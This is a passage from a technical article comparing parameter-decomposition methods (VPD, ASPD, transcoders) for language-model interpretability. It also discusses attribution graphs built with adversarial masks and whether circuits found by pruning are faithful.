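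Each transcoder can receive either clean inputs, which are the vectors that the original model would have computed at its layer, or inputs with propagated errors, which earlier transcoders have already altered. A third option is to replace one MLP at a time. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders trained in each of these ways.

| Method | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with propagated errors | Tested one layer at a time |
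|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 | |
| Trained with propagated errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best | |
| Trained one layer at a time | | 0.56–0.99 | 0.13–0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when the transcoders are trained and tested under the same conditions. With clean inputs and 16 active latents per layer, for example, a per-layer transcoder raises the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. Most of the transcoders fail badly when the test conditions differ from the training conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained with propagated errors learns to compensate for mistakes in earlier layers instead of reproducing its own MLP. They regard VPD's higher loss as an expected consequence of its faithfulness.

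That is a reasonable explanation for the transcoders' failures, but VPD's training was also more varied. It masked a different random subset of matrices at each position, which resembles all three test conditions. A transcoder trained on a random mixture of the three conditions might be stable too. VPD also trained on more data, about 13 billion tokens compared with 500 million for each transcoder.

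VPD's own figures are also hard to reconcile with the earlier table, where keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raised the loss by 0.23. Masking only the MLPs should raise it by less, but here it rises by at least 0.32. The two evaluations may use different settings or text.

### Can a judge spot the odd one out?

An accurate decomposition is of little use if no one can work out what its parts do. Intruder detection tests whether the parts can be understood, using another language model as a judge. The judge gets several passages in which a subcomponent is active and one in which it isn't, and has to find the odd one out. With five passages in total, guessing gives an average score of 0.20. If a subcomponent is active at "is", "seems" and "looks", an intruder centred on "river" should be easy to find.

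VPD's scores rise sharply if we treat subcomponents with importances below 0.1 as inactive. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this threshold justified because dropping those subcomponents raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. With this threshold, VPD scores about as well as transcoders trained on the MLPs' own outputs, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

The researchers had a language model write short labels for 10,000 subcomponents. Some labels are specific, such as "opening parentheses, brackets, braces, and quotes", but another is "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern". The labels for two query subcomponents omit that they respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text, a pattern that is hard to notice in short passages.

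### Decomposing weights with the help of activations

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues proposed activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), a different way of finding rank-one parts. ASPD uses the model's activations to choose among the many possible ways to split a matrix, and trains each matrix's parts on that matrix's own output instead of the model's predictions.

At each token position, ASPD works as follows:

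1. An encoder takes the residual stream vector r_t and computes a score for each of thousands of features. It keeps only the largest scores, 32 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero.
2. Each feature controls the gate of one weight component. If feature c has a positive score, the gate g(t, c) is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. The components with open gates produce an estimate of the matrix's output, ŷ_t = Σ_c g(t, c)(v_c·x_t)u_c.
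4. Training reduces the squared error between ŷ_t and the true output y_t = W x_t. It also requires a decoder to rebuild r_t from the feature scores.

Requiring the scores to rebuild r_t pushes the features to represent information in the residual stream. The gates tie each weight component to one of these features. If a feature represents names, for example, its component can contribute only at tokens where the encoder detects a name. The reading v_c·x_t determines how much the component contributes at those tokens.

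Cao and colleagues pair components with features one to one through the gates. Ideally, they would test how every component affects every feature, but with 24,576 of each, that would take about 604 million tests per training step.

The encoder for a query, key, value or MLP matrix uses the residual stream just before the attention block or MLP that contains the matrix. The encoder for an attention output matrix uses the residual stream after attention, because attention has brought in information from other positions. When Cao and colleagues gave an encoder the matrix's own input instead, many components were active on only a few unrelated tokens. They suspect that the vectors inside an attention block or MLP carry too little of the information in the residual stream.

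An open gate, unlike a high causal importance, means that the component helps rebuild this matrix's output at this token, whether or not later layers use that output. The encoder also works on one token at a time, so words later in the text can't affect the gates. ASPD would open the same gates at "there" whether the next word is "is" or something else, although the causal importance of a key subcomponent at that token can depend on the next word.

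### Results on three larger models

Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on only one matrix in each of three models: the first MLP matrix in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B.

The experiments compared ASPD with VPD, with a version of VPD that is also trained on the matrix's output, and with a transcoder applied to a single matrix. Such a transcoder is almost a special case of ASPD in which one vector both opens the gate and reads the input. All the methods were trained on two billion tokens.

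| Test | Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD with local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder score | GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Overlap | GPT-2 small | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Matching score | GPT-2 small | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
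| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The overlap score compares the sets of tokens on which two components are active. It ranges from 0 (no shared tokens) to 1 (identical sets). It guards against decompositions whose components are each easy to interpret but all respond to the same thing.

The matching score measures whether a component's output has the same meaning as the tokens that activate it. Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and found the feature that each component affected most. A judge then compared the component's examples with the feature's and rated their meanings from 1 (different) to 3 (similar). The table gives the gain over random pairs, so 0 means no better than chance.

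VPD performs at or near chance on Gemma and Qwen in the intruder test. Its components on Gemma also share so many tokens that they are hard to tell apart. ASPD does much better on both models.

The transcoder does about as well as ASPD on Qwen and falls far behind on interpretability only on Gemma. It lacks the feature ASPD uses to rebuild the residual stream, so that feature can't explain most of the improvement over VPD on Qwen. More likely explanations are that ASPD and the transcoder both keep a fixed average number of components active and train on the matrix's output.

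Adding the local loss to VPD improved its intruder score only slightly, and on Qwen the gain was within the margin of error. Overlap on Qwen rose from 0.18 to 0.24, although Cao and colleagues write that the local loss also made the components more diverse on all three models.

### Deleting components from the weights

If components are real parts of a matrix, deleting one should change a specific part of what the matrix does. To test this, Cao and colleagues chose a feature in the separate autoencoder, found the components that seemed to affect it most, and subtracted them from the original matrix:

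W′ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

They then measured the chosen feature's share of the total change in the autoencoder's features. The table shows this share divided by the share obtained by deleting the same number of random components.

| Edit | Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD with local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target feature | GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
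| | Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Sets of 1 to 50 features | GPT-2 small | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 11.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

VPD's components do no better than random ones in this test, while ASPD's usually do several times better. But the ratio exaggerates the difference between the methods. On Qwen, ASPD's ratio is more than seven times VPD's, but ASPD is only 2.7 times as precise in absolute terms: 5.3% of the change falls on a single target feature with ASPD, and 2.0% with VPD. Most of the change falls on other features with every method.

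The test also measures changes only at tokens where a target feature is active, so it can miss damage at other tokens. Such damage can occur because ASPD's gates are not part of the weights. Suppose a matrix multiplies its input by 5, and a decomposition has a component P = 5 whose gate opens only on cooking texts and a component Q = 5 whose gate opens only on sports texts. Each component rebuilds the output perfectly on the texts where its gate is open. But subtracting P from the matrix leaves 0, so the model also fails on sports. If the target feature is about cooking, the test would miss this failure.

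### The circuit behind "Mary and John"

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 components each. They used the result to study the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Other researchers had already identified the attention heads involved, so Cao and colleagues could compare their result with a known answer.

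Their account follows the known circuit from head to head. The names below give the layer and then the head, both counted from 0.

| Head | Where it attends | What its query and key components respond to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | "John" in both | This token is a repeat |
| 4.11 | From "went" to the first "John" | Tokens after a name; names | This token follows a name |
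| 5.5 | From the second "John" to "went" | Names; tokens after a name | This name is part of a repeated pattern |
| 8.6 | From "to" to the second "John" | Prepositions; names, especially repeated ones | Suppress certain names |
| 9.6 | From "to" to "Mary" | Prepositions and verbs linked to a person; names | Predict a female name |

The strength of a connection between components in different heads was measured by multiplying the contribution of one component by how well its writing direction matches the reading direction of the other. The components in heads 3.0 and 5.5 that mark repeats were among the strongest inputs from those heads to the value components of head 8.6. Head 8.6 affects the queries of head 9.6, which then attends to "Mary" instead of "John".

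In one intervention, deleting one query component and one key component from head 5.5 removed its attention to "went". A similar deletion in head 8.6 greatly reduced its attention to the second "John". Cao and colleagues also gave the model a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of it. The component in head 5.5 that they thought signalled a repeated pattern was much more active on the copy, which supports their interpretation.

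The test was easier than finding an unknown circuit because the researchers already knew which heads and positions to examine. They measured how each deletion changed the heads' attention, which shows that the components matter to those heads but not how much each deletion changes the probability of "Mary". Their scores for connections between layers also leave out the rescaling that GPT-2 applies before each layer.

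The components are sometimes too broad to explain the answer. In head 9.6, Cao and colleagues found a component for female names but none for "Mary". The female-name component distinguishes Mary from John but couldn't distinguish her from Anna. Testing a sentence with two women's names would show whether the explanation is incomplete. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in head 5.5, where they found no component specific to tokens that follow "John". They also write that several components with similar descriptions may result from feature splitting.

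Another limitation is that the query, key and value matrices in a layer share their gates, so components with the same number in these three matrices are always active on the same tokens. If component 341 responds to names in both the key and value matrices of head 4.11's layer, these are therefore not two independent findings.

### A closer look at the VPD baseline

The results for Gemma and Qwen raise the question of whether VPD fails on larger models or only failed in this experiment. Cao and colleagues followed much of the original recipe. They used a transformer to predict importances, trained with both random and adversarial masks, and lowered the exponent of the sparsity penalty from 2 to 0.4. But there were several differences from the four-layer experiment:

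- They decomposed one matrix at a time instead of all of a model's matrices together.
- The predictor had four layers for GPT-2 and five for the other models, compared with eight in the original experiment, and its vectors had 512 or 1,024 entries instead of 2,048.
- Training used two billion tokens instead of about 13 billion.
- They gave GPT-2's first MLP matrix 24,576 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues gave 3,072 to a matrix of the same size, and they recommend starting with no more than about twice as many as the model needs.

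The baseline also used the same loss weights and learning rates on all three models. Bushnaq and colleagues report that a new model usually requires adjusting the weight of the importance penalty, the learning rate and the adversary's learning rate.

To check possible objections, Cao and colleagues tried adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically during training, which didn't help. They also repeated the intruder test using only importances above 0.1. VPD's score on GPT-2 rose from 0.37 to 0.53, close to the transcoder's 0.54, but it reached only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. The threshold therefore explains much of the gap on GPT-2 but little of it on the larger models.

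These checks make it unlikely that one badly chosen threshold or sparsity setting caused VPD's failure, but they don't rule out the other differences as causes. The experiment also doesn't show how VPD would perform if researchers decomposed and tuned all of Gemma's matrices together. Cao and colleagues cite another recent parameter decomposition method, from *Targeted recovery of weight-space mechanisms from neural networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), but don't test it.

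### Do the ablation losses help?

The more fundamental disagreement is about how to train a decomposition. VPD requires the subcomponents to sum to the original weights and the model's output to be preserved when subcomponents are ablated, while ASPD requires neither. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that without the ablation requirement, training could produce specialised parts unrelated to how the model works.

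Cao and colleagues tested each one separately and then left them out. They added them to the transcoder and removed them from the version of VPD with a local loss. The table gives results for GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen, in that order.

| Training | Intruder score | Editing ratio, one target |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.54, 0.29, 0.60 | 3.0, 4.3, 2.5 |
| With a loss on the sum | 0.45, 0.24, 0.36 | 1.6, 2.2, 2.6 |
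| With random ablations | 0.18, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.6, 2.6, 1.0 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 |
| Without the loss on the sum | 0.42, 0.24, 0.28 | 0.3, 0.0, 1.1 |
| Without ablations | 0.28, 0.30, 0.27 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 |

Random ablations clearly hurt the transcoder. For VPD, removing the ablations slightly improved intruder scores on Gemma and Qwen, but made edits less precise on all three models. Cao and colleagues call these effects mixed, but still think ablation losses could provide important benefits, such as components that we can edit independently. They are unsure whether such components are achievable in practice.

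In VPD, the components must sum to the original weights, and turning on unused components must not change the output. These requirements depend on each other, but the transcoder never had to meet both at once. If the components sum to the original weights, turning them all on gives back the original matrix. Without that constraint, there is no reason to expect the same output after turning on thousands of extra components. On GPT-2, only 32 of the 24,576 components are on at an average token, so random ablations turn on about 12,000 others. Their reading directions share 768 dimensions, so many will respond to the same input and add errors. The transcoder also trained without adversarial masks, which Cao and colleagues couldn't add without changing its design.

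The intruder scores may be lower because the ablation loss made training harder. Alternatively, the loss may have removed narrow components that were easy to interpret but didn't correspond to anything in the original weights. VPD's developers introduced the loss partly to prevent such components, so lower interpretability could mean that it worked as intended.

### Matching the matrix or matching the prediction?

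The choice of training signal involves a similar trade-off. ASPD's local loss gives direct information about the matrix it decomposes. VPD's signal must pass through every later layer, which may be a serious problem in a deep model. If later layers compensate for most changes to a matrix, the output will contain little information about which way of splitting that matrix is right. It may even be correct, by VPD's definition, to give most of the matrix's subcomponents an importance of 0.

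But a matrix's output can contain a lot that the model doesn't use. Suppose a matrix writes 10 along a direction that later layers don't use and 1 along a direction that determines the next word. Leaving out the large contribution adds 100 to the squared error, while leaving out the small one adds 1. A local loss would therefore give more weight to the contribution that doesn't affect the prediction. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues don't usually train VPD to match internal activations. When they added a loss for matching them, the error in those activations fell only from 0.41 to 0.33.

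Local training makes the results more reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method several times from different random starting points and compared each part with its closest counterpart in another run. For per-layer transcoders, the average cosine similarity was 0.81 with local training and 0.44 with training on the final output. For cross-layer transcoders, the averages were 0.61 and 0.35. VPD averaged 0.48 for the vectors its subcomponents write along and 0.52 for those they read along, but only 0.28 for whole subcomponents.

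They doubt that this shows which method is right, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Still, a researcher who attributes a behaviour to a particular subcomponent may not find that subcomponent in another run.

### Interpretability is not faithfulness

Intruder scores can't settle the dispute about faithfulness. In the example with P and Q, one component is active only on cooking texts and the other only on sports texts. A judge would find every intruder, so both would get perfect scores. But the original matrix has a single part that multiplies by 5 everywhere, and neither component describes it correctly.

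A real part of the model can also get a poor score. The key subcomponent 1.attn.k:329, which helps several heads attend to recent words, is important on nearly every token. The passages where it is active could be about anything, so a judge would have little chance of finding an intruder. We can see its role from how it interacts with a query subcomponent and how attention changes when we remove that query subcomponent.

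VPD's low scores on Gemma and Qwen are still a problem, because an analyst couldn't do much with those components. But Cao and colleagues don't report how much the models' predictions change when we mask the components from either method. Their results therefore don't show whether ASPD is more faithful than VPD, or whether the VPD baseline was faithful at all.

To compare ASPD with VPD directly, we could decompose the four-layer model with ASPD and measure the KL divergence under the same masks as for VPD. ASPD's components don't have to sum to the original weights, so we would first have to add the remainder, W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ. We could then keep the components with open gates and apply random or adversarial masks to the other components and the remainder. If the predictions changed a lot, ASPD's components would usefully describe when the matrix produces certain outputs, but they would not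 be independent parts of its weights.

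## Which components produced one particular next token?

VPD's importance predictor marks an average of 205 subcomponents as important at each token position, because the marked subcomponents have to preserve every prediction in the text. At that rate, the three positions up to "lost" in "The princess lost her crown" would have about 615 in total. To explain only why the model predicts "her" after "lost", Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and search for new importance values on this one text.

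### New importances for one prediction

The search starts from the predictor's values. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 at some position keeps that value, so the search can only shorten the list. It runs for 2,000 steps and minimises

L = 0.5 L_random + 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.09 L_importance.

The first two terms are both −log p("her") at "lost", one measured under random masks and the other under masks optimised to increase it. L_importance is the usual penalty on importance values, with an exponent of 0.3.

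Sharing masks between texts normally limits chance interference, but with only one text the optimiser could exploit it. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore let the optimiser control a subcomponent's mask only at positions where the predictor had marked that subcomponent as important. They set the remaining masks at random.

The loss depends only on the probability of "her", not on how the model divides the remaining probability. The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, which is a loss of 0.53, but a masked model that gives it 1.0 has a loss of 0. The search therefore favours masked models that are more confident in "her" than the original. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a version that uses the KL divergence at "lost", which would penalise this extra confidence. That version is suited to explaining why the model gave these probabilities, whereas the loss they used is suited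 to finding what is enough to produce "her".

### Measuring influence between subcomponents

The new importance values give a list of subcomponents but not the connections between them. For those, Bushnaq and colleagues compute an attribution from each source subcomponent s to each later target c:

attr(s → c) = (∂a_c/∂a_s)* · a_s · g_s.

Here a_s and a_c are the activations of subcomponents s and c, and g_s is the importance of the source, s. The asterisk means the backward pass stops at every subcomponent except the source, so the derivative measures only the direct effect of s on c.

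Suppose the source has an activation of 4 and an importance of 1. Increasing its activation by 1 directly raises the target by 0.5. It also raises an intermediate subcomponent by 2, and each unit increase in the intermediate subcomponent lowers the target by 0.2. The ordinary derivative is 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1, which would give an attribution of 0.4. With the stopped gradient, the derivative is 0.5 and the attribution is 2. The indirect effect appears in the graph as two separate connections, one from the source to the intermediate subcomponent and one from there to the target.

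A direct connection can skip layers, because whatever a subcomponent writes stays in the residual stream, where all later layers can read it. Through attention, a key or value subcomponent at position t₁ can directly influence an attention output subcomponent at t₁ or any later position t₂. All other direct connections stay within one position.

A value subcomponent's attribution depends on how much attention its position gets. Suppose a single head at "lost" gives "princess" 90% of its attention, a value subcomponent at "princess" has an activation of 5, and each unit it writes raises the output subcomponent's activation by 0.4. The attribution is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.8. If "princess" got only 10% of the attention, the attribution would be 0.2.

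### Two routes to "her"

The search with adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two largest attributions to "her" backwards through the graph and found two routes:

| Route | Position | Subcomponent | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | "princess" | 0.mlp.up:327 | Reads the token's embedding |
| | "princess" | 0.mlp.down:3473 | Responds to female names and words about women, among other things |
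| | "princess" | 3.attn.v:676 | Supplies this information to attention |
| | "lost" | 3.attn.o:281 | Raises the score of "her" |
| Verb | "lost" | 0.mlp.up:3063, 0.mlp.down:1189 and others | Respond to verbs |
| | "lost" | 2.mlp.up:401 | Responds mostly to verbs |
| | "lost" | 2.mlp.down:773 | Raises the score of pronouns that could follow |

("Up" and "down" are the first and second matrices of an MLP, and layers count from 0.)

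The gender route changes position only once, in the last layer's attention. The attention key subcomponent there, 3.attn.k:145, is important on almost every token, and the query side is similarly general. The layer therefore routinely brings forward information from the previous token, which is "princess" in this text, rather than responding to that word in particular.

The best evidence for the gender route is that ablating 3.attn.o:281 in the full model makes "his" the top prediction. The description of the earlier steps is less certain because 0.mlp.down:3473 also responds in various unrelated contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

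The verb route stays at "lost" throughout. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as predicting an object pronoun, but "her" is possessive here, so the label is at best approximate. Testing a sentence where the two forms differ, such as "him" and "his", would show which form 2.mlp.down:773 promotes more strongly.

### Six subcomponents or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues then repeated the search using the importance values themselves as masks, instead of random or adversarial masks, so every subcomponent with an importance of 0 was completely off. This search kept only six subcomponents: the four in the gender route, plus 2.mlp.up:401 and 2.mlp.down:773 from the verb route. The table shows the probability of "her" in each case, compared with 0.586 in the original model.

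| Masks used in the test | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the importances | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

Four adversarial updates are enough to reduce the smaller graph's probability for "her" to almost zero, even though the graph predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does in the first two tests. Someone who ran only those tests might wrongly conclude that the rest of the model only hinders the prediction. Searching with random masks kept 14 subcomponents, but the probability of "her" again fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

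Suppose, for example, that the only alternative to "her" is "the". Some subcomponents give "her" a score of 4. Others add 8 to the score of "the", and a third group subtracts 5 from that same score.

| What we keep | Score of "her" | Score of "the" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| Only what supports "her" | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| What supports "her" and what supports "the" | 4 | 8 | 2% |

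Removing everything that affects "the" makes the prediction of "her" more confident, because the support for "the" was stronger than the suppression. An adversary can then bring back only the support, so the graph has to include the subcomponents that suppress "the", even though they contribute nothing to the score of "her". Bushnaq and colleagues give the same explanation for the real graph, whose six subcomponents can't suppress computations that lead to other words.

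The six subcomponents also don't explain how the model finds "princess". None of them is a query or key subcomponent, so when everything else is off, the last layer attends equally to every position up to "lost". The graph still works because it keeps a value subcomponent only at "princess", so attention in that layer passes on nothing from the other positions. The full model instead attends to the previous token, so the small graph replaces a step of the computation as well as leaving parts out.

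But it does identify a real way of producing "her". The same six subcomponents at the same positions also predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown". The probability is 0.895 when the masks equal the importances and 0.275 when the masks are random.

The larger graph isn't complete either, since the probability of "her" falls from 0.586 to 0.443 under attack. It may also include some subcomponents only because the adversary could exploit interference in this one text. The size of each graph also depends on how heavily the search penalises importance. The penalty weight was 0.09 for the graph with 150 subcomponents and 1.0 for the one with six, so comparing their sizes doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial masks.

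### Checking other prompts

For "The prince lost his crown", the original model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The adversarial search kept 160 subcomponents, and the probability fell to 0.383 under attack. Of the 150 subcomponents in the "princess" graph, 95 also appear in this graph at the same positions. As expected, the shared ones include the verb route but not the subcomponents that carry femaleness from "princess".

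The other differences are harder to interpret. Some of the 55 subcomponents that appear only in the "princess" graph may relate to gender, but others may be missing from the other graph because the search found a different set that worked equally well. Repeating the search on the same prompt with different random choices would show how much the graphs vary by chance.

Without adversarial masks, the search again kept six subcomponents. The four that carry information from "prince" to "lost" respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the "princess" prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. This test is weak evidence because it relies on the kind of graph they consider unfaithful. Ablating 3.attn.o:281 gives better evidence, because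 it left the rest of the model intact and the top prediction still changed to "his".

The prompt "< u , v >" tests a different skill. After "v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, so it must have kept track of the open bracket three tokens earlier. The adversarial search kept 158 subcomponents, while the search without an adversary kept 14.

In the larger graph, attention carries information about the bracket from "<" to "v" in more than one layer. Layer 1 does this partly because it routinely attends to recent tokens and partly because one of its key subcomponents responds to punctuation and brackets. This information then helps activate a layer 2 query that matches keys for opening brackets and quotation marks, so layer 2 uses layer 1's output and also carries bracket information from "<" itself.

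Removing layer 2's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the full model reduces the probability of ">" to 0.02, while the probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicts a closing bracket, but no longer the right type. Removing all but one of layer 3's attention output subcomponents in the graph has a smaller effect, reducing the probability of ">" only to 0.498. The remaining one seems to work like a constant that keeps activations at their normal size, and removing it as well ruins the prediction.

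The clearest argument for adversarial masks comes from removing the layer 1 attention output subcomponents at "v":

| Where we remove them | Probability of ">" afterwards |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.015 |
| Graph, masks equal to the importances | about 1.000 |
| Graph, adversarial masks | 0.021 |

The full model depends on these subcomponents. When the importances are used as masks, the graph doesn't seem to depend on them at all, but the adversarial test gives almost the same answer as the full model. The smaller graph has a corresponding gap, since the main route that Bushnaq and colleagues trace through its 14 subcomponents goes from layer 0 at "<" directly to layer 2's attention, skipping layer 1's.

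### What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one text, but we can't use it to calculate the model's output. Suppose a target c depends on two sources, a and b, which both equal 1. Each source has an attribution of 1 whether c = a + b or c = a × b, so the two graphs are identical. But removing a makes c equal to 1 for the sum and 0 for the product.

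Many connections in a transformer, such as those into the query, key and value matrices, are close to simple sums. Connections through MLP neurons and attention are harder to analyze because the effect of one subcomponent can depend heavily on others. As a first step, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much subcomponents of the first MLP matrix push the same neurons at the same positions. Most pairs overlap little, but a few subcomponents interact with nearly all the others, and layer 1 has particularly many interactions. They call the measure crude, and it doesn't show what the interacting subcomponents compute together.

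Because the attributions are gradients, they describe only the effects of small changes and can miss a connection through saturated attention. A thin line in the graph is therefore weak evidence that a connection doesn't matter. Multiplying by g_s also removes every outgoing connection from a subcomponent that the search wrongly gave an importance of 0.

Bushnaq and colleagues can add up attributions over a dataset to find typical connections. They also add up effects on the absolute value of the target's activation, because positive and negative effects may cancel in the first total. Neither total shows where in a text the influence occurred, so explaining a single prediction still requires the separate values for each pair of positions.

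### Do other circuits have the same flaw?

Bushnaq and colleagues believe much of the literature on subnetworks has the problem they found in the six-part graph, and they say in their post about the method that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. Their evidence comes from a few short prompts and one small model, so it can't support such a broad claim by itself.

Independent experiments support the same conclusion. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to find small circuits for particular tasks. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reproduced their main results on small models and compared the circuits with the models they came from.

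In one experiment, the task was nonsense: the correct answer was "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same phrase about Leo. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes (single activations inside the model) that was over 95% accurate. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but pruning shouldn't find a good circuit for a task that the model never learned.

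In the "he" or "she" circuit, attention was uniform, although the original head attended strongly to the name. Uniform attention was enough because the circuit's value nodes responded almost only to names. Something similar must happen in the "princess" graph, where only one position has a value subcomponent.

Another experiment tested whether circuits generalise. The prompts resembled "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The original model was correct 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied largely on the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a good loss, but many of these produced circuits that used only the rule based on the second name.

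Normalisation may make pruned circuits look better than they are. Before the unembedding, these models rescale the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream contains 3 units in the direction that favours "her" and 4 in an unrelated, perpendicular direction, so its length is 5. Rescaling the stream to a length of 1 reduces the part that favours "her" to 0.6. If pruning removes the unrelated part, the part that favours "her" is 1 after rescaling. In the post's experiments, circuits that kept the scaling factors from the original run needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Keeping those factors improved generalisation in one model and made it worse in another, so normalisation is not the whole problem.

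One commenter objected that a real screw's shape can still tell us about its purpose, even if we can also find a usable screw in a heap of random metal. That is a fair reply to the nonsense task, since a method that can invent circuits may also find real ones. It doesn't address the other experiments, in which the circuits' attention and behaviour differed from the model's.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites studies in which many published circuits failed strict tests of sufficiency and necessity, and in which small changes to the ablation method changed the scores substantially. But failing a strict test doesn't show that a circuit has this particular flaw.

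The criticism probably applies more to some ways of selecting parts than to others. A search that adjusts masks until the right word comes out can use any cancellation that helps. A method that ranks parts by their measured effects and then tests the result is less able to do this. Searching over many prompts also leaves fewer accidental solutions than searching over one, although the nonsense circuit worked on a family of prompts.

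A developer of parameter decomposition suggested in the comments on the weight-sparse post that recent work on neurons, which includes the circuits of Arora and colleagues, might have the same problem, but hadn't checked. Arora and colleagues tested whether a circuit was enough by itself and also whether ablating it removed the behaviour. The six-part graph would probably pass the second test too, since removing just one of its subcomponents from the full model changes "her" to "his".

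*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy for backup components, which take over when we remove the main ones. In GPT-2's circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences, removing the main heads that copy the name reduced the preference for the right answer by only 0.14, while removing their backups reduced it by 0.74. With samples of later components also held at their original values, so that these couldn't compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

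Their method, JuntaLearner, removes sets of heads and learns which sets do the most damage, rather than searching for a small set that gives the right answer when everything else is off. They also subtract the damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks, and use a score that penalises circuits for outperforming the original model. That score takes little extra work and would have flagged the six-part graph, which gives "her" 0.895 when the original model gives it 0.586. But none of these tests searches for the worst combination of removals outside the circuit, so a circuit could pass them all and still fail under adversarial masks.

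Attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders have a related problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose computation is known, these transcoders can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations. The error comes from how the transcoders are trained, so a better search over their features wouldn't necessarily remove it.

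The criticism is well supported for methods that optimise masks directly for a task, but nobody has shown that it applies to most published circuits. Researchers could test this on existing circuits by using an optimiser to select which of the excluded parts to ablate, with the same selection applied to many prompts.

### Grouping subcomponents across positions

A graph with 150 nodes would be easier to read if we could group subcomponents that belong to the same mechanism. VPD groups subcomponents that are important at the same position, which works for some parts of the bracket graph. For example, one value subcomponent in layer 1 and two in layer 2 are important at "<", and VPD puts them in a single group for left angle brackets.

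The method can't do the same for an induction head, such as the one in Christensen and Smith's toy model, because the query and key subcomponents matter at different tokens. Over 1,000 texts, each would be important about 1,000 times, but never at the same position, so it would treat them as unrelated. The same applies to 3.attn.v:676 at "princess" and 3.attn.o:281 at "lost".

Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal experiment hosted by Goodfire, suggests that the basic measure is otherwise good. Mayner compared ten ways of measuring which subcomponents belong together. On 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, grouping by shared importance scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by the similarity of output gradients, which Mayner had expected to do better, scored −0.01. These networks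 don't read sequences, so the experiment didn't test mechanisms spread over positions.

Mayner also tested groupings of the four-layer language model's subcomponents. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", ablating the groups based on shared importance lowered the log probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with 1.7 for groups based on one of the gradient measures. Keeping only the selected groups restored almost all of the prediction when they were based on shared importance, and none of it when they were based on that gradient measure. But across the tests, ablating the groups based on shared importance also did more damage to unrelated predictions. Part of their apparent advantage may therefore come from including subcomponents that almost all of the model's predictions depend on.

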